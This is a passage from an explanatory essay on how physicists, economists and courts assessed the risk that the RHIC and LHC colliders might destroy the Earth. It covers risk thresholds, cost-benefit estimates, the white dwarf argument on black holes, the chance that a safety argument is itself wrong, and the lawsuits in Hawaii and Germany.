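Kent's thresholds leave out the experiment's possible benefits, and he concedes that this criticism is partly fair. Physics might lead to discoveries that save many lives, and their probability could easily exceed 10⁻¹⁵, though unforeseen harms are possible too. He denies that the criticism affects his first argument, because people who would refuse to let the collider kill 120 people already know that it has benefits. He adds that benefits may justify a risk but can't make it negligible, and neither laboratory had argued that the physics was worth a real chance of catastrophe.

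Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor, attempted the full calculation in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). *The Big One*, Parson's 2007 review of the book, sets out the figures.

Posner valued the destruction of the Earth at $600 trillion. He took 6 billion deaths, doubled them to allow for future generations, and multiplied by $50,000 per life. He put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million a year, so the expected loss was $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years when he discounted later losses at 3%. He guessed that the research was worth $250 million a year, which over the same ten years left a net benefit of $400 million after the collider's cost of $1.7 billion. Subtracting the expected loss from a disaster turned that benefit into a net loss of $100 million, so on these figures the collider should not have run.

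The valuation of $50,000 per life is strangely low, since economists usually infer a few million dollars from what people in rich countries pay to avoid small dangers. Posner divided that by 100 for any chance of death below 1 in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such small chances. Parson finds none of his reasons persuasive. They may explain why people give little thought to a tiny risk, but not why a death should matter less when it is improbable.

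The probability is no more reliable. Parson says Posner interpolated between the two scientific teams' figures. Those figures were bounds, but a cost-benefit analysis requires an estimate, and none had been agreed. Posner's $500 million is therefore more like an upper limit on the cost of the risk than a measure of its actual cost, which would be zero if dangerous strangelets cannot exist.

Changing either number changes the result. The table starts from Posner's net benefit of $400 million, which doesn't account for the risk of catastrophe, and uses Parson's estimate that a conventional value of life would multiply the loss by 40 to 100.

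| Chance of disaster per year | Value of a life | Cost of the risk | Net value of the collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | Posner's | $500 million | −$100 million |
| 1 in 500 million | Posner's | $10 million | +$390 million |
| 1 in 500 million | conventional | $400 million to $1 billion | 0 to −$600 million |
| 1 in 10 million | conventional | $20 to $50 billion | about −$20 to −$50 billion |

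The benefits are equally uncertain. Posner himself suspected that they might be close to zero, in which case the collider was a waste of money even if it was safe. Parson thinks the exercise usefully forces people to ask what such a machine is for, but is unlikely to settle the matter. He sees the real disagreement as between prudence and the pursuit of knowledge, and thinks people mostly use the numbers to defend a decision they have already made.

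### The asteroid test

Some people at Brookhaven and CERN preferred to compare the collider with dangers that already exist, an approach Kent calls the "asteroid test". His citations for this include an internal Brookhaven memo of February 2000, written after the panel's first report and before the experiments began.

An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Such an impact might well kill everyone, so the natural chance of extinction from this cause is perhaps 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per year. Under the test, an artificial danger is acceptable if it is below about 10⁻⁹ or, in a stricter version, far below it.

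RHIC does not clearly pass even the lenient version of the test. The main bound from exploding stars is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, twice the limit, and the weaker bounds from the Moon are hundreds of times above it. Only the most favourable bound from the Moon is low enough. A risk at the limit would mean about six expected deaths a year, so anyone who accepts Kent's reasoning about the 120 deaths will find the test too lax.

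Kent objects mainly to the principle of the test, because he sees no reason why one danger, however large, should excuse people who add another that they could easily avoid. Almost everyone alive will die of natural causes within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not defend itself by saying that these deaths were few compared with the natural ones. He also points out that asteroid impacts are no longer unavoidable, since scientists were already studying how to deflect asteroids. He admits that many thoughtful people find the test reasonable. The test is useful for judging scale, since a danger a million times smaller than one we have always lived with should probably not be our first priority. That helps us decide where to spend effort on safety, but it doesn't give anyone permission to create the danger.

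Calogero accepts a much stricter form of the comparison. He would allow a worthwhile project given a reliable guarantee that its chance of causing an ultimate catastrophe was below one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) per year, 10,000 times lower than the chance of a large impact. The most favourable bound on RHIC's risk is twice this limit.

Calogero would apply the limit only to large undertakings, which are few and attract careful oversight. If each of 6 billion people could take a one in a trillion risk of ending the world every year, the combined risk would be about 0.6% a year, and humanity would probably not last two centuries. A tolerable limit therefore depends on how many people will take risks under it. Calogero had molecular biology in mind, where small groups can do potentially dangerous work cheaply.

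### Would strict limits stop research?

Kent calls it defeatist to worry that hardly any human activity could meet thresholds such as 10⁻¹⁵. Regulators already use limits of around one in a million, and he thinks that scientists could get many powers of ten lower for specific dangers if they tried. At RHIC they could have done more theoretical work and run cautious preliminary experiments to test their understanding before using the full machine. He accepts that this might delay or rule out some interesting research. He would reconsider a limit if somebody showed with real examples that it was unworkable.

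His answer works better for RHIC than for research in general. Physicists could bound the danger there because cosmic rays had already produced vast numbers of similar collisions. Most new technologies have no such natural record, so a figure like 10⁻¹⁵ has to come from theory. Probably no one could be confident enough in a theoretical argument to certify that number, let alone 10⁻²². As literal conditions for approval, the two thresholds would probably forbid much harmless work because nobody could prove it harmless.

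A demand for zero risk would be even worse. Calogero notes that a physicist could show that every breath we take has some chance, however small, of ending the world. Physicists' reluctance to say "never" can therefore sound more alarming than they intend. In 1999 the *Sunday Times* quoted the physicist John Nelson as saying that a danger at RHIC was "astonishingly unlikely" but that he could not prove there was none. When Kapusta repeated the quotation in a talk six years later, a man in the audience shouted that he was John Nelson and that the newspaper had misquoted him.

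### If theory rules the disaster out

Many physicists considered the discussion of thresholds irrelevant. When a writer for The Harvard Crimson asked experimental physicists at Harvard about Posner's calculation, they unanimously rejected it. One of them, Gary Feldman, replied that risk-benefit analysis "is only useful if the risk is non-zero". Jaffe and colleagues took much the same position, saying that basic physics excluded a strangelet disaster.

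Kent does not try to refute this, because his conclusion is only about the bounds. After the revision, neither Kent nor the panel claimed that the bounds were sufficient by themselves, so their dispute was narrower than it looks.

A convincing theoretical argument that a catastrophe is impossible makes a risk threshold unnecessary, as it did for igniting the atmosphere. The question at Brookhaven was whether the theory was good enough. Calogero thought negatively charged strangelets were most unlikely to exist, and even less likely to be produced in a hot collision, but wrote that the relevant calculations were ones "nobody knows how to reliably perform". A single mistake about how hundreds of quarks behave together could affect both judgments. He was not seriously worried, because he trusted the experts, but he was disturbed that they had not tried harder to put numbers on their confidence.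 He would have found it puzzling if the laboratories had spent less than a few per cent of the experiment's cost on the problem.

Calogero also warned against getting a reassuring number by multiplying a small probability based on theory by the small bound based on cosmic rays, as an eminent colleague had suggested to him. He compared this with drawing a ball from a box that contains one black ball and one white. Theory gives a 1/2 chance of drawing black, and a record of past draws also gives about 1/2. Multiplying them gives 1/4, which is wrong because they are two estimates of the same chance.

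### Candour and public relations

Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson made an early attempt to set an example in their *Nature* commentary, "Taking serious risks seriously" (1999). They looked for calculations rather than laughing at the fear or relying on the word "unlikely". They found those calculations in the two reports, and ended by saying how reassuring it was that someone had "bothered to calculate" the risks. Calogero approves of the principle more than of their execution. He complains that they repeated the argument from the Moon without mentioning that the other group of physicists had already found a serious gap in it. He also criticises *Nature* for rejecting that group's own paper as too specialised and then publishing a comment on it.

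His broader complaint is that colleagues he spoke to seemed more concerned with how their words would affect the public than with getting the facts right. He thinks this is dangerous because scientists who mute their disagreements are more likely to miss a mistake, and the exchange between the two groups had just shown how useful open criticism could be. He also thinks that a public that catches scientists slanting the facts will stop believing them and may turn to demagogues instead. Oddly, he is willing to let a laboratory's public relations staff play down dangers to some extent, as long as the scientists do not. The public probably would not notice the difference, and Brookhaven's director had already used the flawed first report to play down the danger.

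The astronomer Martin Rees and Piet Hut set an example of early attention to such a danger by studying vacuum decay in 1983, many years before RHIC ran. Rees later wrote about collider disasters for a general audience, and tabloids seized on a passage about the Large Hadron Collider in one of his books. Gizmodo then called his claims unsupported and pointed out that he was not affiliated with CERN. The tabloids did exaggerate, but Kent and Calogero both wanted to hear from people who did not work for the laboratory.

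### Agreeing on a limit beforehand

Kent also proposed a procedure that does not depend on either of his thresholds. He wanted people to agree on acceptable risk limits before a particular experiment came up, and scientists to start investigating early whether the experiment could meet them. He also wanted experts with no stake in the outcome to take part in the discussion. He did not expect complete agreement on a number, but thought even a range of carefully argued opinions would be better than leaving the matter to whichever physicists a laboratory consulted.

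This is the most persuasive part of his paper. Somebody who sets the limit after seeing the calculation can always set it just above the answer, and Compton may have chosen his three in a million this way. Brookhaven ordered its review in July 1999, when the collider was already built and had begun test runs. Calogero argues that a laboratory should pay for such a study before it has spent so much that cancelling the project becomes almost unthinkable.

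Finding experts without a stake is harder, because the people who understand heavy-ion collisions best tend to be those who most want to see the results. Posner doubted that the Brookhaven panel was disinterested. Kapusta replies that its two experimenters had never, as far as he knew, worked together, that its two theorists had not then written a paper together, and that physicists enjoy proving each other wrong. That is some protection against a panel of friends, but all four members could still have hoped the experiment would go ahead. Kapusta grants that having one side argue for the experiment and another against makes good sense to a lawyer. Calogero recommended the same arrangement, with a "red team" assigned to try to prove the collider dangerous.

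Neither he nor Kent proposed giving anyone the power to stop an experiment, but Posner did. He asked Congress to consider a federal board that would review projects in fields such as high-energy physics and nanotechnology, and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. This would not have resolved one of Calogero's concerns, because an American board would be deciding for a world that is mostly not American.

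Kent's arithmetic has had more influence than his procedure. Parson and the Environmental Law Institute both discuss the bounds in terms of everyone exposed, but there is little sign that either laboratory ever adopted a numerical limit in advance. Brookhaven's public web page *Black Holes at RHIC?* still relies on the panel's conclusion that there are "no credible mechanisms" for a catastrophe.

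## Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider and the chance that a safety argument is wrong

The Brookhaven panel quickly dismissed the risk of black holes, because under the ordinary laws of gravity no accelerator comes close to making one. That argument did not apply to the LHC, because CERN designed it to collide protons at 14 TeV and theorists had meanwhile proposed that gravity might be far stronger at very short distances than physicists had assumed.

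In everyday terms, 14 TeV is very little energy. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), the report of CERN's LHC Safety Assessment Group, compares it to the energy of two colliding mosquitoes. But the LHC concentrates this energy in a space smaller than a proton.

### Extra dimensions and Hawking radiation

Gravity is extremely weak compared with the other forces between particles. One proposed explanation is that space has extra dimensions, curled up too small for us to notice, and that gravity spreads into them while the other forces do not. At distances smaller than the extra dimensions, gravity would then strengthen much faster than Newton's law predicts. With *n* extra dimensions, the force between two particles a distance *r* apart would be proportional to

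1 / *r*^(2 + *n*).

Halving the distance between two objects makes the gravity between them 4 times stronger, but with two extra dimensions it would make it 16 times stronger. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) calculate how large the extra dimensions would have to be for gravity to become strong at about 1 TeV. Two extra dimensions would need to be about half a millimetre across, and three about 4 nanometres. If gravity were that strong, two quarks colliding at the LHC might form a black hole. Some theorists predicted as many as one black hole per second.

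Nearly all physicists expected these black holes to vanish at once. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking had calculated that black holes give off radiation and lose mass, and that the smallest do so fastest. One made at the LHC should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. There is also a more general reason to expect decay, which is that in quantum physics an object decays unless a conserved quantity, such as electric charge, prevents it. A black hole made from two quarks has no conserved quantity that the quarks lacked, so it should be able to turn back into ordinary particles.

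However, nobody has directly observed Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano accept that its original derivation used assumptions that appear to be invalid, but they point to later derivations that avoid the problem. The physicist William Unruh, who had helped to raise doubts about the original derivation, called it "nonsense" in the summary of a 2007 talk but thought the effect itself was "almost certainly right".

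CERN's previous safety report, from 2003, had ruled out danger from black holes on the grounds that they would evaporate, according to *The Black Hole Case*. Giddings and Mangano investigated what would happen if they didn't.

### Black holes that do not evaporate

As with strangelets, the Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions does not by itself show that black holes made at the LHC would be harmless, because the speeds differ. Ellis and colleagues estimate that cosmic rays have already caused as many such collisions on the Earth as 100,000 complete LHC programmes would. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would travel at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the planet, whereas a few of those made at the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

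Quarks are electrically charged, so a black hole made from them would usually start with a charge, and matter slows charged particles in a well-understood way. If cosmic rays made charged black holes, the Earth would stop those with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Both have survived billions of years of cosmic rays, so stable charged black holes must be harmless.

A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge without evaporating. That would be strange, because charge loss depends on quantum principles much like those behind Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole would lose its charge but not evaporate, but they assumed this could happen and calculated how fast such a black hole would grow.

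At first the black hole would swallow only the particles it ran into. As it grew, its gravity would pull nuclei away from their atoms, and later the surrounding material would flow into it like a fluid. How long this would take depends mainly on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If that distance is short, ordinary, weak gravity would govern most of the black hole's growth, which would be very slow.

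Giddings and Mangano calculated how quickly a black hole would grow inside the Earth, using assumptions that made growth as fast as possible. They then repeated the calculation for a white dwarf, using assumptions that made growth slow. A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star, with about the mass of the Sun packed into a ball the size of the Earth. The table counts time as a dimension, so ordinary space-time has four.

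| Dimensions of space-time | Fastest growth in the Earth | Slowest growth in a white dwarf |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | tens of thousands of years | a few thousand years |
| 7 | about 6 billion years | about 80 million years |
| 8 or more | about 100 billion years or more | not needed |

With seven or more dimensions, the Sun would die before the black hole could do any damage. With six dimensions, or in certain versions of five, the Earth might last only a few hundred thousand years. In those cases, the argument that the LHC is safe depends on the white dwarfs.

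### Eight white dwarfs

The argument from white dwarfs holds only if cosmic rays reach a white dwarf with enough energy to make black holes, the star is dense enough to stop the black holes, and the star is older than the time a black hole would take to consume it.

A neutral black hole produced by a cosmic ray would typically have to cross millions of kilometres of rock before it stopped, so the Earth's survival proves little about neutral black holes. Giddings and Mangano found that a white dwarf with the mass of the Sun is dense enough to stop even the heaviest black holes the LHC could make in five or six dimensions. They also found that thousands would accumulate there within 10 million years, even if all the cosmic rays were iron nuclei, which are much less effective than protons at making black holes.

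Many white dwarfs, though, have strong magnetic fields, which drain energy from cosmic rays before they reach the star. The argument works only for stars that are heavy, old and weakly magnetic, and Giddings and Mangano list eight such stars. Four of them are at least a billion years old. If the LHC could make black holes that grew dangerously fast in the Earth, all eight stars should have disappeared long ago.

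If gravity returns to its ordinary strength at distances below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly inside the Earth to matter. If gravity does so above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs that still exist. These ranges cover every possible distance, and they overlap enough that a modest error in either limit would not leave a gap.

Neutron stars provide a further check because they are so dense that they would stop a black hole almost immediately. However, their magnetic fields are a bigger obstacle to incoming charged particles than those of white dwarfs. Giddings and Mangano therefore had to consider other ways black holes could form there, such as through neutrinos, which have no charge. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, later used white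 dwarfs and neutron stars in a similar study of a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's collision energy.

### The official report

The Safety Assessment Group had five members, four of them at CERN. One member, Mangano, helped review the LHC's safety partly on the basis of his own paper. According to *The Black Hole Case*, the group had the paper before the public or other scientists did.

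Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". They referred to white dwarfs and neutron stars in general, and were less careful than Giddings and Mangano about which stars the argument needs. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee went further, calling the group's work "proof" and saying it relied only on "solid experimental facts and firmly established theory". The committee's description is too strong, because the argument depends on a model of how a hypothetical object moves through a star.

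The report was stronger on strangelets, because it could use data from Brookhaven. Kent had objected to the argument from the Moon partly because collisions between iron nuclei might differ from collisions between gold nuclei. By 2008, physicists at RHIC had collided copper nuclei, which are similar to iron, and found that the same simple model of a hot furnace described the results for both copper and gold. The model also implied that the LHC was less likely than RHIC to make strangelets. This evidence supported the panel's assumptions, but physicists got it by running RHIC, the machine those assumptions were meant to show was safe.

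Nobody published a probability for a black-hole disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford.

### Plaga's objection

In August 2008 Plaga, a physicist in Bonn, argued that the evidence from white dwarfs did not cover one dangerous possibility. *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes produced at particle colliders* (Plaga 2008) supposed that small black holes do evaporate, but much more slowly than Hawking predicted, and that their radiation becomes stronger as they grow. He based this on a model by the physicists Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms.

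In his example, a black hole trapped in the Earth reaches a mass of about a kilogram in just over 2 milliseconds. By then its radiation is so intense that it pushes further matter away as fast as gravity pulls it in, and the black hole stops growing. It continues to release as much energy every second as a 12-megaton bomb, about 1,300 times the heat that flows out of the Earth's interior. In a white dwarf, the same process would release only about one ten-thousandth of the energy the star already loses as it cools, so white dwarfs could contain such black holes and still look normal.

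Within weeks, Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* that Plaga had overstated the power by a factor of 10²³. They said he had used the four-dimensional relation between mass and size where it did not apply. Smaller black holes are hotter, so the radiation depends on size. A black hole of about a kilogram would be tiny and very hot in ordinary four-dimensional spacetime, but with an extra dimension it would be vastly larger and therefore cold. A black hole as large as Plaga's should radiate about a tenth of a microwatt.

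Plaga answered in a revised version of his paper that Giddings and Mangano had applied their own theory of black holes and ignored the one he was using. Giddings and Mangano seem to have the stronger argument, because a scenario that assumes Hawking radiation is weaker than usual should not produce radiation 10²³ times stronger than usual. In 2009, Casadio, Harms and a colleague also argued that black holes would not grow catastrophically in their own model. Plaga objected that they had assumed the extra dimension was curved on a scale of about a micrometre, while experiments allowed up to 44 micrometres and he calculated that growth became catastrophic above about 15.

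Plaga also raised a difficulty that the reply did not address. Giddings and Mangano considered only black holes with at least three times the mass at which gravity becomes strong, because nobody can reliably predict how lighter ones behave. Plaga pointed out that the lighter ones might still exist and might pass through a white dwarf without stopping. The evidence from white dwarfs therefore cannot rule out danger from every black hole the LHC might make, though this doesn't show that the lighter ones would be dangerous.

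Plaga suggested two modest precautions. He wanted CERN to raise the collision energy by a factor of about two at a time, instead of starting at more than five times the previous record, and to set up the detectors to identify a long-lived black hole and stop the machine. Technical problems later reduced the first step to a factor of about 3.5. If the precautions were cheap, they might have been worth taking even for someone who thought Plaga was probably wrong.

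### The formula for argument failure

Plaga tried to find a particular mistake, while Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg asked in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) what to do about mistakes that nobody has found. They argue that when a report gives the probability of a disaster, it gives the probability given that its reasoning is sound. Argument failure is the possibility that the reasoning is unsound.

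Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, and the second is the same calculation for the case where the argument is unsound. This is a basic rule of probability, so nobody disputes the formula itself.

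Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. It looks solid, and we think there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. Even if it does, disaster is unlikely, and we give that another 1 in 1,000. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The total risk is about one in a million, 1,000 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Even if the report's figure had been 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be about one in a million.

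The result depends heavily on P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. The table varies only this chance, keeping the report's figure of one in a billion and the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. The expected deaths assume that a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, roughly the world's population at the time. These figures are invented and are not estimates for any collider.

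| Chance of disaster if the argument fails | Total chance of disaster | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 13 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 6.5 |

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientific work contains serious errors, including how often journals retract, or formally withdraw, papers. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database had been retracted. Under one statistical model, the estimated rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws could be higher.

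They also looked at simple arithmetic done under pressure to get it right. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of the drugs they give. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, so Ord and colleagues guessed at a rate of about 1 mistake in 1,000 simple calculations. By their count, the paper by Dar and colleagues that derived the bound from exploding stars takes around 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be

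1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰ ≈ 0.3%,

far larger than the risk that the paper was trying to bound.

A safety argument can be wrong even if its arithmetic is correct. Ord and colleagues distinguish between the theory, the model that applies it to a particular case, and the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of the theory: nobody then knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from inside.

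Ord and colleagues' main example of a model failing is the Castle Bravo test, whose designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. Ord and colleagues give the standard explanation, that the designers overlooked a reaction in lithium-7. If Bates and Chadwick are right that this reaction added little to the yield, experts got the yield wrong and then believed the wrong explanation for about seventy years.

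Bravo shows that very able physicists can make a large mistake even when they know the stakes are high. Ord and colleagues picked it because it went wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often such mistakes happen. The designers were also predicting the size of an explosion they knew would happen, which is different from deciding whether something can happen at all.

The other figures are also a rough guide at best. They come mostly from medicine and count errors of every kind, but an error in a safety argument matters here only if it affects the conclusion. The Brookhaven panel's mistake about black holes, for example, only overstated the danger.

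### Applying the formula to the LHC

Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the risk a decision-maker might tolerate, without claiming to know the actual risk of the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiments, and 6.5 billion people are exposed, the probability that the safety case is flawed and disaster occurs must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, which they considered generous, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Under Kent's stricter standard of less than one expected death, that chance must be below about 1.5 in a million.

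*Probing the Improbable*, published in a journal in 2010, called it "overly bold" to assume a figure below even 0.15% without a substantial argument. It concluded that the 2008 report should not be the final word, and that relying on it alone would require more work by people from several disciplines, not just physicists. The Oxford Martin School's summary of the paper says that the risks are "larger than the official estimates", but CERN had published no estimate of the probability, and the paper did not produce one.

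The 0.15% figure is the weak point. Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what this number should be, and then treat a low value as the one that needs defending. A physicist could reply that we do have some idea, because even if the argument from white dwarfs fails, a disaster still requires extra dimensions of the right size, black holes that neither evaporate nor stay charged, and one slow enough for the Earth to trap. Each of these seems unlikely or at least uncertain for reasons unrelated to white dwarfs.

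Ord and colleagues partly accept this. They praise Giddings and Mangano for using several layers of argument, so that a later one still applies if an earlier one fails. Three independent arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, would have a 1 in a billion chance of all failing, but arguments by the same physicists about the same objects are rarely that independent. Two of these layers, however, may work together better than independent ones would. If physicists are wrong about Hawking radiation, they are probably also wrong about the similar process that removes a black hole's charge. The black holes would then stay charged, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun would show that they are harmless.

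The same mistake can therefore defeat one argument and strengthen another, which a single figure for the reliability of the whole report doesn't capture. This is a good reason to think that if the report contains a flaw, disaster is much less likely than a reader might first guess, though how much less is a matter of judgement.

### Objections to the argument

If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, a flaw in the report could mean that the true risk is much higher, but it can be lower by at most one in a billion. This answers one of the objections Ord and colleagues discuss to their own method, that a flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower than reported, which is true of ordinary risks.

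Another worry is that the argument forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They answer that, with no plausible mechanism for a disaster, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. This helps, but people can still disagree about what counts as a plausible mechanism. Physicists had described in detail how a stable, neutral black hole might consume the Earth, though most of them also thought that such a black hole could not exist. Whether the LHC is more like the pencil or more like Castle Bravo depends on how much weight that opinion deserves.

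Ord and colleagues' own argument may also be wrong, but they reply that this matters less than it seems to. If there is a 90% chance that the report's figure of one in a billion is right, and a 10% chance that the risk is one in a million, the average risk is still about one in 10 million, or 100 times the report's figure.

"Probing the Improbable" recommends having other people repeat the calculations independently and appointing a red team, as Calogero had wanted at Brookhaven. CERN had appointed a single group to assess the collider's safety.

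### What our own survival can show

*Probing the Improbable* also describes a flaw that critics found in the safety case for RHIC after the collider had been running for five years. As with vacuum decay, nobody would be alive to notice the destruction of the Earth. If collisions destroyed nearly every planet within a few billion years, anyone able to check the record would live on one of the few planets that happened to survive, and would find no disaster in it. This observer-selection effect makes the Earth's survival much weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

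*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) gets round this by using the date when the Earth formed. Suppose disasters strike each region of space once every *T* years on average. The fraction of regions still intact after a time *t* is then

e^(−*t*/*T*).

If disasters are frequent, most surviving observers should live on planets that formed early, before their region was destroyed. The Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. If disasters came once every billion years, a region would be about 55 times less likely to last 9 billion years than 5 billion, so our late arrival would be a surprising coincidence. Tegmark and Bostrom compared the Earth's date with a model of when planets form, and concluded that natural disasters of this kind happen less than once in a billion years. The Brookhaven panel's work suggested that accelerators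 add less than a thousandth of the natural risk, which gives a bound of

10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹² per year.

*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* alleges a fundamental error in this reasoning. The Earth's formation date is informative only if a disaster can also prevent planets from forming later. Vacuum decay would do that, because it destroys the whole region. But a danger that strikes only existing planets gives early planets no advantage, since every planet has to survive for the same few billion years before observers appear on it. Tegmark and Bostrom had included hostile space-colonising robots among their disasters, but the critique points out that these would more likely attack existing planets than wait aeons for new ones to form. The same objection seems to apply to a black hole that destroys a single planet.

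The critique also rejects Tegmark and Bostrom's description of 10⁻¹² as "reassuringly small". That figure equals the limit Calogero would have accepted and is 1,000 times Kent's first threshold. With 6.5 billion people, it implies at most 0.0065 expected deaths a year, counting only people alive now.

The selection effect does little to weaken the argument that black holes are not a danger, because that argument relies on distant white dwarfs, and we would still be here to notice if a black hole had consumed one. The effect matters more for vacuum decay. Ellis and colleagues ruled that out by citing "the continued existence of the Universe", but Tegmark and Bostrom had explained three years earlier why that evidence was weak.

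## Attempts to stop the colliders in court

While physicists argued about the safety reports, several people asked courts to stop the colliders. None succeeded, and only one court said much about the danger itself.

Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* had helped start the dispute over RHIC, was the first to sue. He tried to stop Brookhaven from running the collider and failed, and in 2008 he sued to stop the LHC.

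### The suit in Hawaii

In March 2008 Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, filed a complaint without a lawyer in the federal court in Hawaii. They sued the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the American laboratory Fermilab and CERN. They asked the judge to stop the LHC from operating because, they said, it might destroy the Earth by creating a strangelet, a black hole or a magnetic monopole (a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, which some feared would make ordinary matter decay). According to the legal blog Conflict of Laws, one of them told the *New York Times* that he was targeting the American defendants and did not know whether CERN would appear in court.

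The plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions" before taking them. The case therefore depended on whether a machine in Europe counted as a major action of the American government.

Judge Helen Gillmor decided that it was not, and dismissed the case on 26 September 2008. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008), she considered how much the United States had paid for the collider and how much control it had. It had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9%, and an earlier court had found 10% too little. The United States was also only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. Gillmor concluded that she had no jurisdiction, so she did not rule on the government's other arguments or on the physics.

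One of those arguments was that the plaintiffs had sued too late. Tan, in a law review article, reports the government's position that any duty to study the LHC arose in 1997 or 1998, when the agencies committed to it, and had since expired. But theorists first suggested in 2001 that the LHC might make black holes, so a study done in 1997 or 1998 could hardly have covered that danger.

Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that it belonged in the political process. That process offered Americans little, since Congress had already spent the money and had no vote at CERN.

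Wagner appealed, and in August 2010 three judges upheld the dismissal. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reports that they did so because Wagner had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and because the US government did not control the LHC. The first reason goes further than Gillmor had, but it concerns what Wagner had shown. The judges did not weigh the safety reports against their critics. Zyga's *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (2010) notes that the collider had already reached half its full energy by then.

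### CERN's immunity and the European cases

Suing CERN in its member states was harder still, because treaties give the intergovernmental organisation immunity from their courts for its official work. International bodies normally have such immunity so that one country's courts can't take charge of something that many countries own together. In return, CERN has to offer some way of settling private disputes, such as arbitration. *The Black Hole Case* found no sign that any objector had tried this, and says it probably would not have helped, since CERN controls the form of the arbitration.

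A German woman living in Zürich sued CERN there in 2008, and the Swiss courts dismissed the case because CERN has legal immunity. Another applicant, in a case against Austria, asked the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg for interim measures to halt the LHC. The court refused on 29 August 2008 in a short email that gave no reasons.

The woman in Zürich also tried to get around the immunity by suing Germany, one of CERN's 20 member states. She wanted the German government to use its position in CERN to keep the collision energy at levels older accelerators had already reached, at least until experiments had refuted the warnings. She said that in the worst case the Earth had less than five years left. Two administrative courts ruled against her in 2008, finding that she had not shown a sufficiently probable danger and that the government had assessed the risk properly.

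Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), then refused to hear her complaint, but gave much fuller reasons than the other courts. It accepted that the state has a duty to protect life, and that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Where the possible harm is "apocalyptic" in scale, current science must rule it out for practical purposes. If experts cannot fully rule out an intelligible route to such a disaster, a government must stop taking part in the project.

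This is a demanding standard, and the woman lost because she had not shown that it applied. The judges held that anyone seeking to trigger the duty must first explain coherently how the disaster would happen and address the evidence against it. A general distrust of physical laws is not enough, nor is a demand that the state disprove the warning. By her own account, some of her supporting ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", had never appeared in a scientific publication. The judges added that scientists overwhelmingly considered the experiments safe (*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, 2010).

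The court also said that judges cannot settle a scientific controversy. They can check only whether the government has assessed the risk responsibly, and the government may rely on established scientific knowledge. This is sensible, but it leaves open where the government gets that knowledge. When a court in North Rhine-Westphalia later rejected the woman's claim as well, it cited CERN's own safety reports of 2003 and 2008, according to NBC News' *German court rules that collider won't destroy Earth*. The judges deferred to a government that relied on physicists, many of whom worked for CERN.

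The Constitutional Court did not decide whether the duty to protect life applies when the danger comes from an international organisation to which Germany belongs. Even if the complainant had won, Germany would have had only one of 20 votes on CERN's council, which takes most decisions by simple majority.

### What a judge could examine

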